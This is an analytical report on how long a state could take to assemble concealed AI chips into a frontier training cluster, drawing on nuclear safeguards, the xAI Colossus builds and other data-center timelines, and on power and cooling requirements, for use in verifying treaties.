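# How long it takes to turn concealed AI chips into a working frontier training cluster

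## What does assembly time measure, and why does a limit on AI chips depend on it?

Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would slow or stop the development of the most capable AI systems. Most of these would limit AI chips, the specialized processors on which companies train new models, or limit how many of them anyone may connect into one system. Each state would first declare the AI chips on its territory, and inspectors would then verify the count and monitor the chips. The main weakness of such an agreement is that a state could leave chips out of its declaration.

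Suppose a state has declared most of its AI chips but kept 100,000 in warehouses. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that all AI chips sold so far have the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, so 100,000 H100s would be less than 1% of the total. Public records might not reveal the undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. It concludes that somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. Those chips evaded American export controls, and the Chinese government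 may still know where they are, but the estimate makes a hidden stock of 100,000 plausible in size.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that undetected chips can violate an agreement directly once their combined computing power exceeds its limit. But the chips can't compute anything until someone installs them, and installation can be slow even for a company eager to use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained of "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. He lacked what he called "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and water ready for use.

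Assembly time is the delay between having chips and being able to train with them. A long delay gives inspectors a chance to catch a violation before the violator finishes training a model, even if their first count missed some chips. If the delay is short, the agreement depends on the first count finding almost all of them.

### From a chip to a cluster

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI training. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as examples; the H100 belongs to the Hopper generation. Manufacturers mount several accelerators, commonly eight for Hopper, in a server with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers sit in a rack, a cabinet with its own power supply. A cluster is a group of accelerators, usually spread across many racks, with connections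 fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. Very fast links inside a server or rack form the scale-up network, and the switches and cables between servers or racks form the scale-out network.

Besides AI chips, a working system includes switches and network cards, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, a building and land, according to Epoch AI's notes to its data on chip component costs. Chips stored as complete servers already have their host processors and perhaps their network cards, but they still lack most of the other items.

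A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents could consist of 100,000 H100s or roughly 43,000 TPUv7s. The conversion relies on paper specifications, and real performance can differ from them. Epoch AI also counts chips from delivery, and cautions that they may need more time before they are online in a data center.

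Training a large model requires a cluster, meaning many chips joined by a fast network, because the chips must repeatedly exchange results. The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. At each step, every chip processes its own portion of the data, or holds its own portion of the model, and computes how the weights should change. The chips must pool these corrections, called gradients, before the next step, or they would end up training different models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large training runs as using hundreds or thousands of AI chips, connected by high-bandwidth links, for weeks or months and through thousands or millions of such updates. Without a fast network, chips that have electricity could still train many small models or answer users' questions with a finished model, but they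 could not train a single large model efficiently.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a possible control based on this difference. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another, but their connection to the outside is too slow to exchange gradients and can only send out text. They also warn that distributed training, in which separate sites cooperate on one run, could let several groups of, say, 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. A cluster that matters to an agreement therefore need not be in one building.

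A cluster that is already running needs no assembly, which is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would secure the largest clusters first. Chips in a warehouse are a slower threat because they must first be assembled into a cluster, and assembly time measures that delay.

### The test for adequate warning

Assembly time runs from the decision to use concealed chips until a cluster of them trains stably. It covers transport and installation, power and cooling, the network, and commissioning, which means testing and repairing the hardware until it can sustain a training run. Breakout time is assembly time plus the time to train the prohibited model. For the other parties, detection time runs from the start of the violation until one of them has convincing evidence of it, and response time runs from that evidence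 until a countermeasure takes effect. The agreement gives warning only if:

**assembly time + training time > detection time + response time**

Both sides of the inequality must be measured from the same event. A state that hides chips breaks the agreement when it files a false declaration, perhaps years before it decides to use them, so detection time could mistakenly be counted from the declaration and assembly time from the later decision. The decision to assemble is the more useful starting point for both. If inspectors find the warehouse before then, detection time is zero and the whole breakout time remains for a response.

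In a hypothetical case, assembly takes six months, training three, detection five and response three. The model is ready after nine months and the countermeasure takes effect after eight, a margin of one month. If assembly took one month and nothing else changed, the violator would finish after four months, four months before the countermeasure. In practice, the two sides of the inequality are linked, because a long and visible construction project also gives other parties more to notice.

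The end of training is the right deadline because a finished model is very hard to take back. Shavit notes that anyone who holds the weights can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware, which needs far less communication between chips than training does. Seizing the cluster afterwards would prevent the next run but not recover the model. The real deadline may be slightly earlier, because developers save intermediate copies during a run and a partly trained model can already be useful.

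The margin may also change over the life of an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a "response window" that shrinks as computing power grows.

### Significant quantities and conversion times

The idea of judging an agreement by how much time it gains comes from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programs for signs that a state is diverting material to weapons. To plan inspections, it needs to know how much missing material is dangerous and how quickly a state could use it.

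The IAEA measures the amount of material in "significant quantities". The 2022 edition of its Safeguards Glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. The IAEA measures speed by "conversion time", the time required to turn a given form of material into the metal components of a bomb. Its target for detecting a diversion is the "timeliness goal", which it set in the 2001 edition at one month, three months or one year, depending on the material. Longer goals may apply where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. All the figures below are planning values or estimates.

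| Form of the material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium, 8 kg uranium-233, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
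| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235; thorium | 75 kg uranium-235; 20 t thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the 2001 edition, the IAEA's rule is that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. For weapons-usable metal, however, the one-month goal is several times longer than the conversion time, so a state could finish the metal components before the next scheduled inspection. There is some slack, because conversion time excludes transport to the conversion facility, assembly of the device and everything after it. But the goals don't allow for response time, and under the stricter warning test several of them would seem to leave too little margin. In its 2022 edition, the IAEA uses "detection time" to mean the time available to detect a step towards a weapon, whereas the warning test uses the time that detection actually takes.

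The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, known as the JCPOA, made a length of time a political target. A White House fact sheet defined Iran's "breakout timeline" as the time it would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* put that time at two to three months before the deal and at 12 months or more under it. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* gave the amount needed as roughly 25 kg of uranium enriched above 90%.

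The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* attributes the extra months to combined limits on equipment and material. Iran could install at most 6,104 centrifuges, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and could stockpile at most 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. The extra months disappeared when these limits lapsed in practice, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put Iran's breakout time at one week or less as of November 2024. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and Iran announced its termination in October 2025, according to an encyclopedia article on doc.surf.

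### How far the nuclear comparison carries

Conversion time closely resembles assembly time. Both start with the violator already holding the controlled item, and both depend on that item's initial state. Plutonium metal takes days to turn into a bomb component, while irradiated fuel takes months. Similarly, the work needed to put warehoused accelerators into use depends on the building they will go into. Nuclear and AI verification also share the problem of undeclared facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that an early IAEA inspection system, designed around declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, although other parties discovered the weapons programs, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with substantial preparation, verifying rules on AI training would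 be about as hard as problems that nuclear inspectors have managed.

The word "breakout" means slightly different things in the two fields. Under the Iran deal, breakout ended when a state had the fissile material for a weapon, which it still had to build. For AI, it ends when the model is trained, so no manufacturing step remains.

The comparison is weaker on dual use. Uranium also has civilian uses, but an inspector can measure its enrichment, and material enriched to 90% is hard to explain as power-plant fuel. Accelerators have no comparable property to measure. Shavit compares them to centrifuges, which can produce either reactor-grade or weapons-grade uranium depending on how long they run and how they are configured. He argues that even at a known data center, there is no easily observable difference between training a beneficial model and training a harmful one. Inspectors therefore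 need other evidence of a violation, such as the chips' absence from a declaration or records of what they computed.

The larger difference is that AI has no equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium. Nobody knows how many accelerators are enough to train a dangerous model, and the number depends partly on how long the developer is willing to wait. Half as many chips can perform the same total FLOP in about twice the time, if training uses the same share of their theoretical speed. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the computing needed for dangerous capabilities may decrease over time, which would make a hidden stock of chips more dangerous as it ages. But a violator who wants to match the frontier needs more computing over time, because, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, new computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months. Proposed treaties set numerical thresholds, but these are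 policy choices made under uncertainty, without the physical basis of a significant quantity.

### Prepared, converted and new sites

Conversion time for nuclear material depends on its chemical form, and the nearest counterpart for concealed AI chips is the site where they will run. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the 100,000 chips in the warehouse case would need about 100 megawatts, which few buildings can supply without preparation.

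A prepared site has power, cooling and a network, and lacks only the chips. A converted site is an existing building with industrial-scale power, such as a factory, but without data-center cooling or networking. At a new site, the violator must provide the building, power, cooling and network. Assembly times for the same 100,000 accelerators can therefore be quite different across the three types of site, so an estimate is of little use unless the type of site is specified.

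The IAEA calculates conversion time on the assumption that all the necessary facilities exist, that the state has tested its processes and that the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are ready. Applying this convention to AI chips is the most cautious choice, and it means assuming a prepared site and counting little more than installation and commissioning. Nadella's complaint suggests that spare prepared sites are scarce even for one of the largest data-center operators. But a commercial operator has every reason to fill such a building at once, while a government planning a violation might be willing to leave one empty. Assembly time would then exclude the years spent building the site, although other parties would have had those years to notice the construction.

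## How fast have large training clusters been built?

The best evidence on assembly time comes from clusters that companies have built openly. These companies are racing one another, so they have nearly as much reason to hurry as a state that is breaking an agreement. Their progress can also be dated from satellite images, permits and public statements. The fastest well-documented case is Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and network equipment, announced that the two companies had built it in 122 days and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. The 19 days almost certainly cover only part of the 100,000-chip cluster. If a violator could have that many concealed chips training in 19 days, hardly any agreement would give enough warning.

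### How xAI built Colossus

xAI started with a building, a former Electrolux appliance factory, so Colossus is closer to a converted site than to a new one. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, when workers added a road. Musk announced on September 2 that the cluster was online and had taken 122 days "from start to finish", as Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (2024), so his count must begin around May 3. Hetzner also wrote that xAI selected Memphis only in June, which may be when the choice became public.

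The factory's main shortcoming was its electricity supply. xAI had only 8 megawatts available when training began in July, according to Datatechvibe's *xAI's Memphis Supercluster is Live, with up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*. Epoch AI estimates that the full cluster of 100,000 GPUs needed 139 megawatts for its computing equipment, excluding cooling, or about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 8 megawatts would run fewer than 6,000 GPUs. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the region's power, approved more than 100 megawatts for the site, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*, but xAI did not wait for a full grid connection.

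xAI rented power and cooling equipment for Colossus, its Memphis cluster. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus* claims that xAI leased generators and about a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States, though this is weaker evidence because it comes from a vendor's blog. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, report that the site had about 240 megawatts of gas turbines from a single rental company a year after training began. The turbine permit that Epoch AI cites, dated July 2025, also came a year after training began.

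The permanent installations took much longer. Epoch AI found that the second substation was still not quite connected in March 2025, when 200,000 GPUs were already online. xAI cooled the early cluster with air-cooled chillers and later replaced them with cooling towers. The last chillers were out of use by February 2026, nearly 22 months after work began. The cluster had by then grown well beyond its first 100,000 GPUs, but the gap roughly indicates how much time the rented equipment saved.

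The servers in xAI's Colossus cluster came in liquid-cooled racks, which Kennedy (2024) described in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*. Supermicro, the server maker, sponsored his tour, and Musk approved it. Each rack holds eight servers with eight H100 GPUs each, and a unit that pumps coolant through them. Eight racks form a group of 512 GPUs. The cluster fills four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each, or more than 1,500 racks in total. Radiators in the racks' rear doors remove the heat that the liquid misses, so the halls didn't need massive air handlers.

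The GPUs' power draw jumps up and down within milliseconds as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. According to Kennedy, these swings caused enough trouble that the team put Tesla battery units between the power supply and the servers.

### What the 19 days and the 122 days measure

Musk announced the start of training on July 22, 2024, describing 100,000 H100s on a single network (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk fires up the most powerful AI training cluster*, 2024). Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* reported that it was unclear how much of the cluster was online. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 32,000 GPUs were online, with the rest to follow by the fourth quarter, according to Datatechvibe. Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 were online on August 11. Between a quarter and a third of the planned GPUs were therefore probably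 in service when training began.

If NVIDIA's 19 days ended on July 22, the first rack arrived on July 3. The count can't have ended on September 2, when Musk declared the cluster online, because the first rack would then have arrived on August 14, and according to Epoch AI, 25,000 GPUs were already running on August 11. Counting from July 3, it took about 61 days to go from the first rack to all 100,000 GPUs. Data Center Frontier writes of the "deployment of these GPUs, in 19 days", as if the figure covered all 100,000.

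| Date | Day of the 122-day count | Event | Status of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2024 | 9 days before | Workers add a road at the factory | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| May 3 | 0 | The count begins | Calculated from Musk's claim |
| July 3 | 61 | First rack arrives | Calculated from claims by Musk and NVIDIA |
| July 22 | 80 | Training begins on part of the cluster | Claimed by Musk |
| August 11 | 100 | 25,000 GPUs, 35 MW | Estimated by Epoch AI |
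| September 2 | 122 | 100,000 GPUs, 139 MW | Claimed by Musk; power estimated by Epoch AI |
| February 17, 2025 | 290 | 200,000 GPUs, 278 MW | Estimated by Epoch AI, partly from Musk's statements |

The September date comes largely from Musk's own statements. Epoch AI's matching entry is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI uses company statements among its sources. Kennedy saw all four halls running, but on a later visit, in December 2024 at the latest. There is some reason for caution about Musk's statements. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that he later announced another xAI site had reached one gigawatt when a satellite image from Epoch AI suggested it had only about 350 megawatts of cooling. The 122-day figure could be some weeks too short, but it is probably not off by a factor of two.

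xAI's figure for doubling the cluster is harder to accept. In *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI claims that it built Colossus in 122 days, after being told it would take 24 months, and then doubled it in 92. Those figures add up to 214 days, but the timeline on the same page covers 276, from May 2024 to February 2025. NVIDIA described the doubling as already in progress on October 28, 2024, and 92 days from then would end in January. Counting from September 2, 2024 to February 17, 2025, the date Epoch AI gives for the doubling, the second 100,000 GPUs took 168 days, longer than the 122 claimed for the first 100,000.

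None of these counts includes the time to obtain the first chips. According to Hetzner, xAI had a head start because it took AI chips that Tesla, Musk's car company, had already received. It also raised $6 billion in May 2024. The servers were an existing design, since Kennedy had seen a prototype at a conference in 2023. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying GPUs on a large scale usually takes about half a year. Leaving this time out makes little difference for a violator, who already has the concealed chips. But it is unclear when xAI ordered its switches, cables and cooling equipment, and a violator who had stored only chips would have to add any wait for the other equipment.

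### Slower builds

xAI used the same approach again at a second site in Memphis, Colossus 2. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, the project began on March 7, 2025, when xAI acquired a warehouse of a million square feet. They counted 119 chillers there by August 22, enough for about 200 megawatts, and concluded that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months in Texas. But six months was the time to install cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* places the first working cluster, of about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, at October 19, nearly eight months after land clearing began on February 28.

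The power supply seems to have been finished last. In early September the chillers were in place but the gas turbines were not fully connected, according to Epoch AI. The turbines were across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators had allowed xAI to run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists 300 megawatts of grid power at the first site and none at the second.

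Companies that start from bare land have needed much longer. Amazon's Indiana campus for the AI company Anthropic took about 16 months from land clearing to its first seven working buildings, according to the dates in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took about as long to get one building working, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Microsoft took 30 months at its site near Atlanta and 33 months at its site in Wisconsin, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

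At the best-documented Chinese site, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, the first AI building took 20 months and had only 42 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that an AI supercomputer in the United States takes about three years from breaking ground, and warned that China can build large projects at staggering speed (Paoli, 2025). The Huawei campus doesn't support his warning, but one campus is thin evidence about a country, and the supply of Huawei's chips may have mattered more than construction.

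| Site | Type | Start of work | First operation | Months | IT power then | Basis for the operation date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Converted | April 24, 2024 | September 2, 2024 | 4 | 139 MW | Company claim |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Converted | February 28, 2025 | October 19, 2025 | 8 | 239 MW | Estimate from images and a company filing |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | New | May 31, 2024 | September 26, 2025 | 16 | 103 MW | Estimate from images and company statements |
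| New Carlisle, Indiana | New | February 9, 2024 | June 23, 2025 | 16 | 398 MW | Estimate from images |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | New | October 8, 2023 | June 11, 2025 | 20 | 42 MW | Estimate from images |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | New | April 9, 2023 | October 14, 2025 | 30 | 321 MW | Company statement for the month |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | New | July 14, 2023 | April 16, 2026 | 33 | 369 MW | Company claim |

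The dates and power figures come from Epoch AI, and the months are calculated from the dates. For Colossus 1, the table uses the date of the first 100,000 GPUs because the 25,000 in August were a small part of the planned cluster. All the power figures are estimates, though some draw on company data.

Some of the operation dates are more reliable than others. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives October 2025 as the start in Atlanta. For Horinger, Epoch AI inferred the date from the completed structure and from colored smears in satellite images that suggest turning cooling fans. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, provided that power and cooling are in place. Part of the 16 months at New Carlisle rests on a similar assumption. Companies also use "operational" differently, some to mean the first power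 draw and others a working cluster.

Estimates of size can change considerably. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a reduction in Horinger's estimated power from 184 to 170 megawatts. On the same day, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of another Huawei campus's computing power from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents.

Even with generous allowances for error, the two converted sites took much less time to build than the five new ones. Size explains little of the difference, because a company can put up several buildings at once. Amazon brought nearly 400 megawatts into operation in less time than Huawei needed for 42. Whether a site was converted or new mattered more, although xAI built both converted sites, and its methods and willingness to take risks surely contributed to their speed. The table leaves out projects that stalled, so it probably makes the industry as a whole look faster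 than it is.

### From the first rack to a working cluster

A violator with a prepared site would avoid most of the months in the table. The remaining work starts when the racks arrive, and three of these builds give a rough idea of how long it takes.

The first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 took about 61 days from the first rack, an average of some 1,600 GPUs or 26 racks a day. In Abilene, Oracle began receiving GB200 racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI judged three months enough to reach about 50,000 GB200s, equivalent to 127,000 H100s. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, a post by Musk showed some racks already installed at Colossus 2 in July 2025. The first cluster there was online about three months later. Clusters of roughly 100,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents therefore took two to three months from the first racks.

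All three are estimates, and they may overstate the work involved. The companies were still finishing buildings or power supplies when the racks arrived, so some racks may have stood idle. Their chips also came in batches. A violator with a finished building and all its chips in storage would avoid both delays, but it could use only installers it trusted.

Later expansion can go faster than the first stage, but it doesn't always. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 took almost eight months to reach 239 megawatts and about eight more to reach 946. The second stage of Colossus 1 was slower than the first.

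### What a concealed build would share with the fast cases

A government breaking an agreement could give the project the same priority as xAI gave Colossus, and probably more. Money should not be an obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus and the infrastructure around them cost $5.3 billion, and a violator has already paid for the chips. According to Hetzner, Memphis officials agreed to Colossus so quickly that it caused alarm, and permits would matter even less to a government, which can exempt its own projects. A government may also be able to divert grid power from other users, which xAI could not do.

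A concealed project would most clearly lack the advantage of open procurement. xAI rented its temporary power on a scale that suppliers and analysts noticed. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that xAI's main rental company owned 600 megawatts of turbines in 2025, that about 400 megawatts were serving xAI, and that xAI accounted for 67% of the company's order book. A buyer who had to avoid attention could not rely on the open market in this way. It would need to own the equipment beforehand or accept slower supply, and ordinary waiting times for power and cooling equipment are long.

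A concealed project would also lack the manufacturers' help. NVIDIA says it built Colossus jointly with xAI, and Kennedy, who visited during construction and again afterwards, thought that only "a surge of experts" had made the speed possible. Under an agreement, the chip and server makers' engineers, like a large force of outside contractors, might be unavailable or might report what they saw. Losing these workers would slow the installation of racks and the network, which is most of the work at a prepared site.

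The fast builds were also easy to see from above. The chillers and turbines that saved xAI so much time stood outdoors, where Epoch AI could count them. A violator who did without such equipment to stay hidden would lose some of that speed, so a concealed project that starts without a prepared site would find it hard to match the four months at Colossus.

### Which durations are floors and which are typical

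The floor for judging an agreement is the shortest build time that a cautious inspector should assume. It may be shorter than the fastest build on record, because a state with years to prepare might build faster.

The 19 days are a minimum for starting some training at a prepared site, with perhaps 25,000 to 32,000 GPUs. Assembling a full 100,000-GPU cluster takes longer, because builders must also install the remaining GPUs and deal with the failures that are common in a cluster's first weeks. Two months is the best supported minimum for installing 100,000 GPUs, and the three months at Abilene and Colossus 2 are closer to typical among very capable builders.

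The minimum for a converted site is four months, which is how long xAI took to build Colossus 1. Even with an experienced team, xAI needed almost eight months to build a larger first cluster at Colossus 2. There are too few such projects to say how long a conversion typically takes, but eight months is a more reasonable central guess than four.

New sites have typically taken 16 to 33 months to first operation. Broader estimates are similar or longer. Epoch AI estimates one to two years for a data center costing about $3 billion and two to three years for one costing $10 billion or more. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the building shell alone in most American markets, and an average wait of four years for power. Abilene and New Carlisle were the fastest of the five new sites, at 16 months, but this is weak evidence of the minimum possible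 time. Both were commercial projects on open land, and a government that could order power and labor to be assigned to the project might finish sooner.

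## How long do power and cooling take?

Power and cooling account for much of the difference between two months at a prepared site and 16 months or more at a new one. A violator's delay therefore depends on how many megawatts the chips need and how many the site already has.

### The load of 100,000 H100s

An H100 in a standard server draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts. The rest of the server also needs power. NVIDIA's datasheet for its eight-GPU server, the DGX H100, gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. The extra 575 watts power the host processors, memory, network cards and fans, and cover losses in the power supplies. Housing 100,000 GPUs takes 12,500 of these servers, which draw up to 127.5 megawatts in total, usually rounded to 130.

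Switches, storage and management servers add roughly 10%, which brings the load to about 140 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates almost the same load, 139 megawatts, for the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus. In 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a cluster of this size would need about 150 megawatts. The published figures of 130 and 150 therefore differ mainly because the lower one covers only the servers. The remaining gap between 140 and 150 is probably rounding and a safety margin.

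None of these figures includes cooling. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total power to the power of its computing equipment. A ratio of 1.25 at peak load is a reasonable assumption for a site built in a hurry, and it brings the total to 175 megawatts. *Explained* (Singh, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPUs account for about 40% of the power of frontier AI data centers at peak, so 70 megawatts of GPUs also imply a site of 175 megawatts. The exact match is partly luck, since the estimate describes data centers with several kinds of chips.

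| Peak load | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | 0.7 MW | 7 MW | 70 MW |
| Complete servers | 1.3 MW | 12.8 MW | 127.5 MW |
| With network, storage and management servers | 1.4 MW | 14 MW | 140 MW |
| Whole site, with cooling and electrical losses | 1.75 MW | 17.5 MW | 175 MW |

The first two rows follow from the manufacturer's specifications, and the last two are estimates. Average use is lower, but the supply has to cover the peaks because chips training one model work in step and reach their peaks together. A violator with too little power could still start with some of its chips, as xAI did. It could also lower the power limit on every chip, which usually reduces speed by a smaller percentage than power use.

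Newer chips need less power for the same computing speed. According to Data Center World, OpenAI and Oracle plan to run 450,000 GB200 GPUs on 1.2 gigawatts in Abilene, or about 2.7 kilowatts per GPU for the whole site. A GB200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so GB200s equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need only about 105 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents fits recent chips but understates the power that actual H100s need by more than 40%.

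### From the grid to the rack

A load of 175 megawatts, about what 145,000 American homes use on average, requires a connection to the high-voltage grid, typically at more than 100,000 volts. At a substation, large transformers lower the voltage to between 10,000 and 35,000 volts. Switchgear, a set of heavy circuit breakers and controls, then divides the power among the buildings and cuts off any circuit that develops a fault. Smaller transformers beside the halls lower the voltage again, to 400 or 480 volts, and cables or overhead metal bars carry the power to the racks. Power supplies in the racks or servers convert it to direct current for the chips.

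Commercial data centers also have backup batteries, which carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Customers who rent computing expect this protection, but a training run can resume from its last saved copy after a power cut. A violator could therefore leave out most of the generators and accept some lost work. It would probably still want batteries, since xAI needed them to smooth rapid swings in the chips' power use.

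Smaller clusters need less of this chain. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs only one or two transformers of the kind that serve a factory or large office building, and many local distribution lines could supply it. A cluster of 10,000 usually needs its own lines from a nearby substation.

On-site generators can replace the grid connection, but they need fuel, usually from a gas pipeline. The site also still needs much the same equipment between the generators and the racks.

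### Waiting for a new supply

The grid connection is usually the slowest part. Lovely puts the average wait for power at American data centers at four years, but a site near unused grid capacity can avoid most of that. Cleanview's *Eight New Gas Plants Will Power Amazon's Next Wave of Data Centers* credits such capacity for the speed of Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon used transmission lines and grid capacity from the coal era and built no new power plants or high-voltage lines. It declared the first buildings operational 18 months after construction began, and the campus passed one gigawatt six months later. Epoch AI's satellite-based dates make the first interval about two months shorter.

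Such places have become harder to find, and Amazon now depends on new gas plants elsewhere. Cleanview counts 17.5 gigawatts of planned gas generation for Amazon's data centers. These plants take a long time to complete even after a developer has secured the turbines. The developers of one at Homer City, Pennsylvania, announced it more than a year before construction began, and they expect its first turbines to produce power in 2027.

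The equipment inside the site has its own waiting times. In 2024 and 2025, American buyers typically waited two to four years for a large power transformer and one to two years for switchgear or large diesel generators. These are rough industry figures, and waits in 2026 may differ. Waits vary widely with size and voltage, and small clusters have an advantage because their transformers are closer to standard products.

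A violator would also need plumbers and electricians, and skilled labor can be as scarce as equipment. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that an executive at Amazon's cloud division told his team that Amazon would have to build housing for construction workers in West Texas because the area has too few plumbers and electricians. The workers would have to stay for the two or three years that the projects take.

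A government can shorten some of these waits by law. Cleanview reports that in January 2024 Mississippi's legislature passed three bills for large data-center investors in two days. One let the local utility build power plants and transmission lines without the usual certificate of need. The utility avoids that review but still has to obtain transformers and turbines.

Planning ahead would shorten the wait more than any change in the law. A state that already has transformers and switchgear in storage doesn't have to wait for them, and a state that has kept 100,000 chips in warehouses for years could have stored this equipment too. An inspector who counts on a two-year wait for transformers is assuming that the violator didn't stockpile them.

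### Taking over an industrial supply

Using an existing industrial power supply avoids the slowest steps if the supply is large enough. Many factories have far less than 175 megawatts. The one xAI used in Memphis had only 8 megawatts available at first. But aluminum smelters, some steelworks and former power stations have connections that can carry hundreds of megawatts.

| Item | At a site with a large enough industrial supply | At a new site |
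|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Available once the previous user stops or cuts back | Must be built, or replaced by generators |
| Substation and main transformers | Usually reusable | Must be ordered and installed |
| Main switchgear | Partly reusable | Must be ordered and installed |
| Transformers and distribution near the racks | Mostly new, because machines and furnaces need different voltages and layouts | New |
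| Batteries | New | New |
| Backup generators | Optional for training | Optional for training |
| Chillers and water pipes | Mostly new; cooling towers or a water intake may be reusable | New |

The table is an engineering judgment, and an individual site could differ on any row. It suggests that a conversion mostly avoids the multi-year items but still requires a lot of electrical and plumbing work. It is hard to tell from Colossus 2 how long this work takes by itself, because xAI installed chillers, turbines and racks there in overlapping stages.

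A government that controls its electricity system could order a smelter to shut down and free up its grid connection almost at once. The four-year average for a new connection is therefore a poor guide to how long such a government would need, unless it has no suitable industrial site or doesn't want to give one up.

### Removing the heat

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the computing equipment for 100,000 H100s gives off about 140 megawatts of heat that must be carried out of the building. The required coolant flow is the heat output divided by the coolant's heat capacity per unit volume and by its temperature rise. For a rise of 10°C, cooling takes about 11,600 cubic meters of air per second, but only 3.3 cubic meters of water, because water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air.

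In an air-cooled hall, fans draw cool air through the servers and air handlers cool it again, usually by passing it over pipes of cold water. In a liquid-cooled hall, liquid absorbs most of the heat at the chips. Either way, a large cluster normally needs a facility water loop, a circuit of pumps and pipes that carries warm water out of the hall and brings cooler water back.

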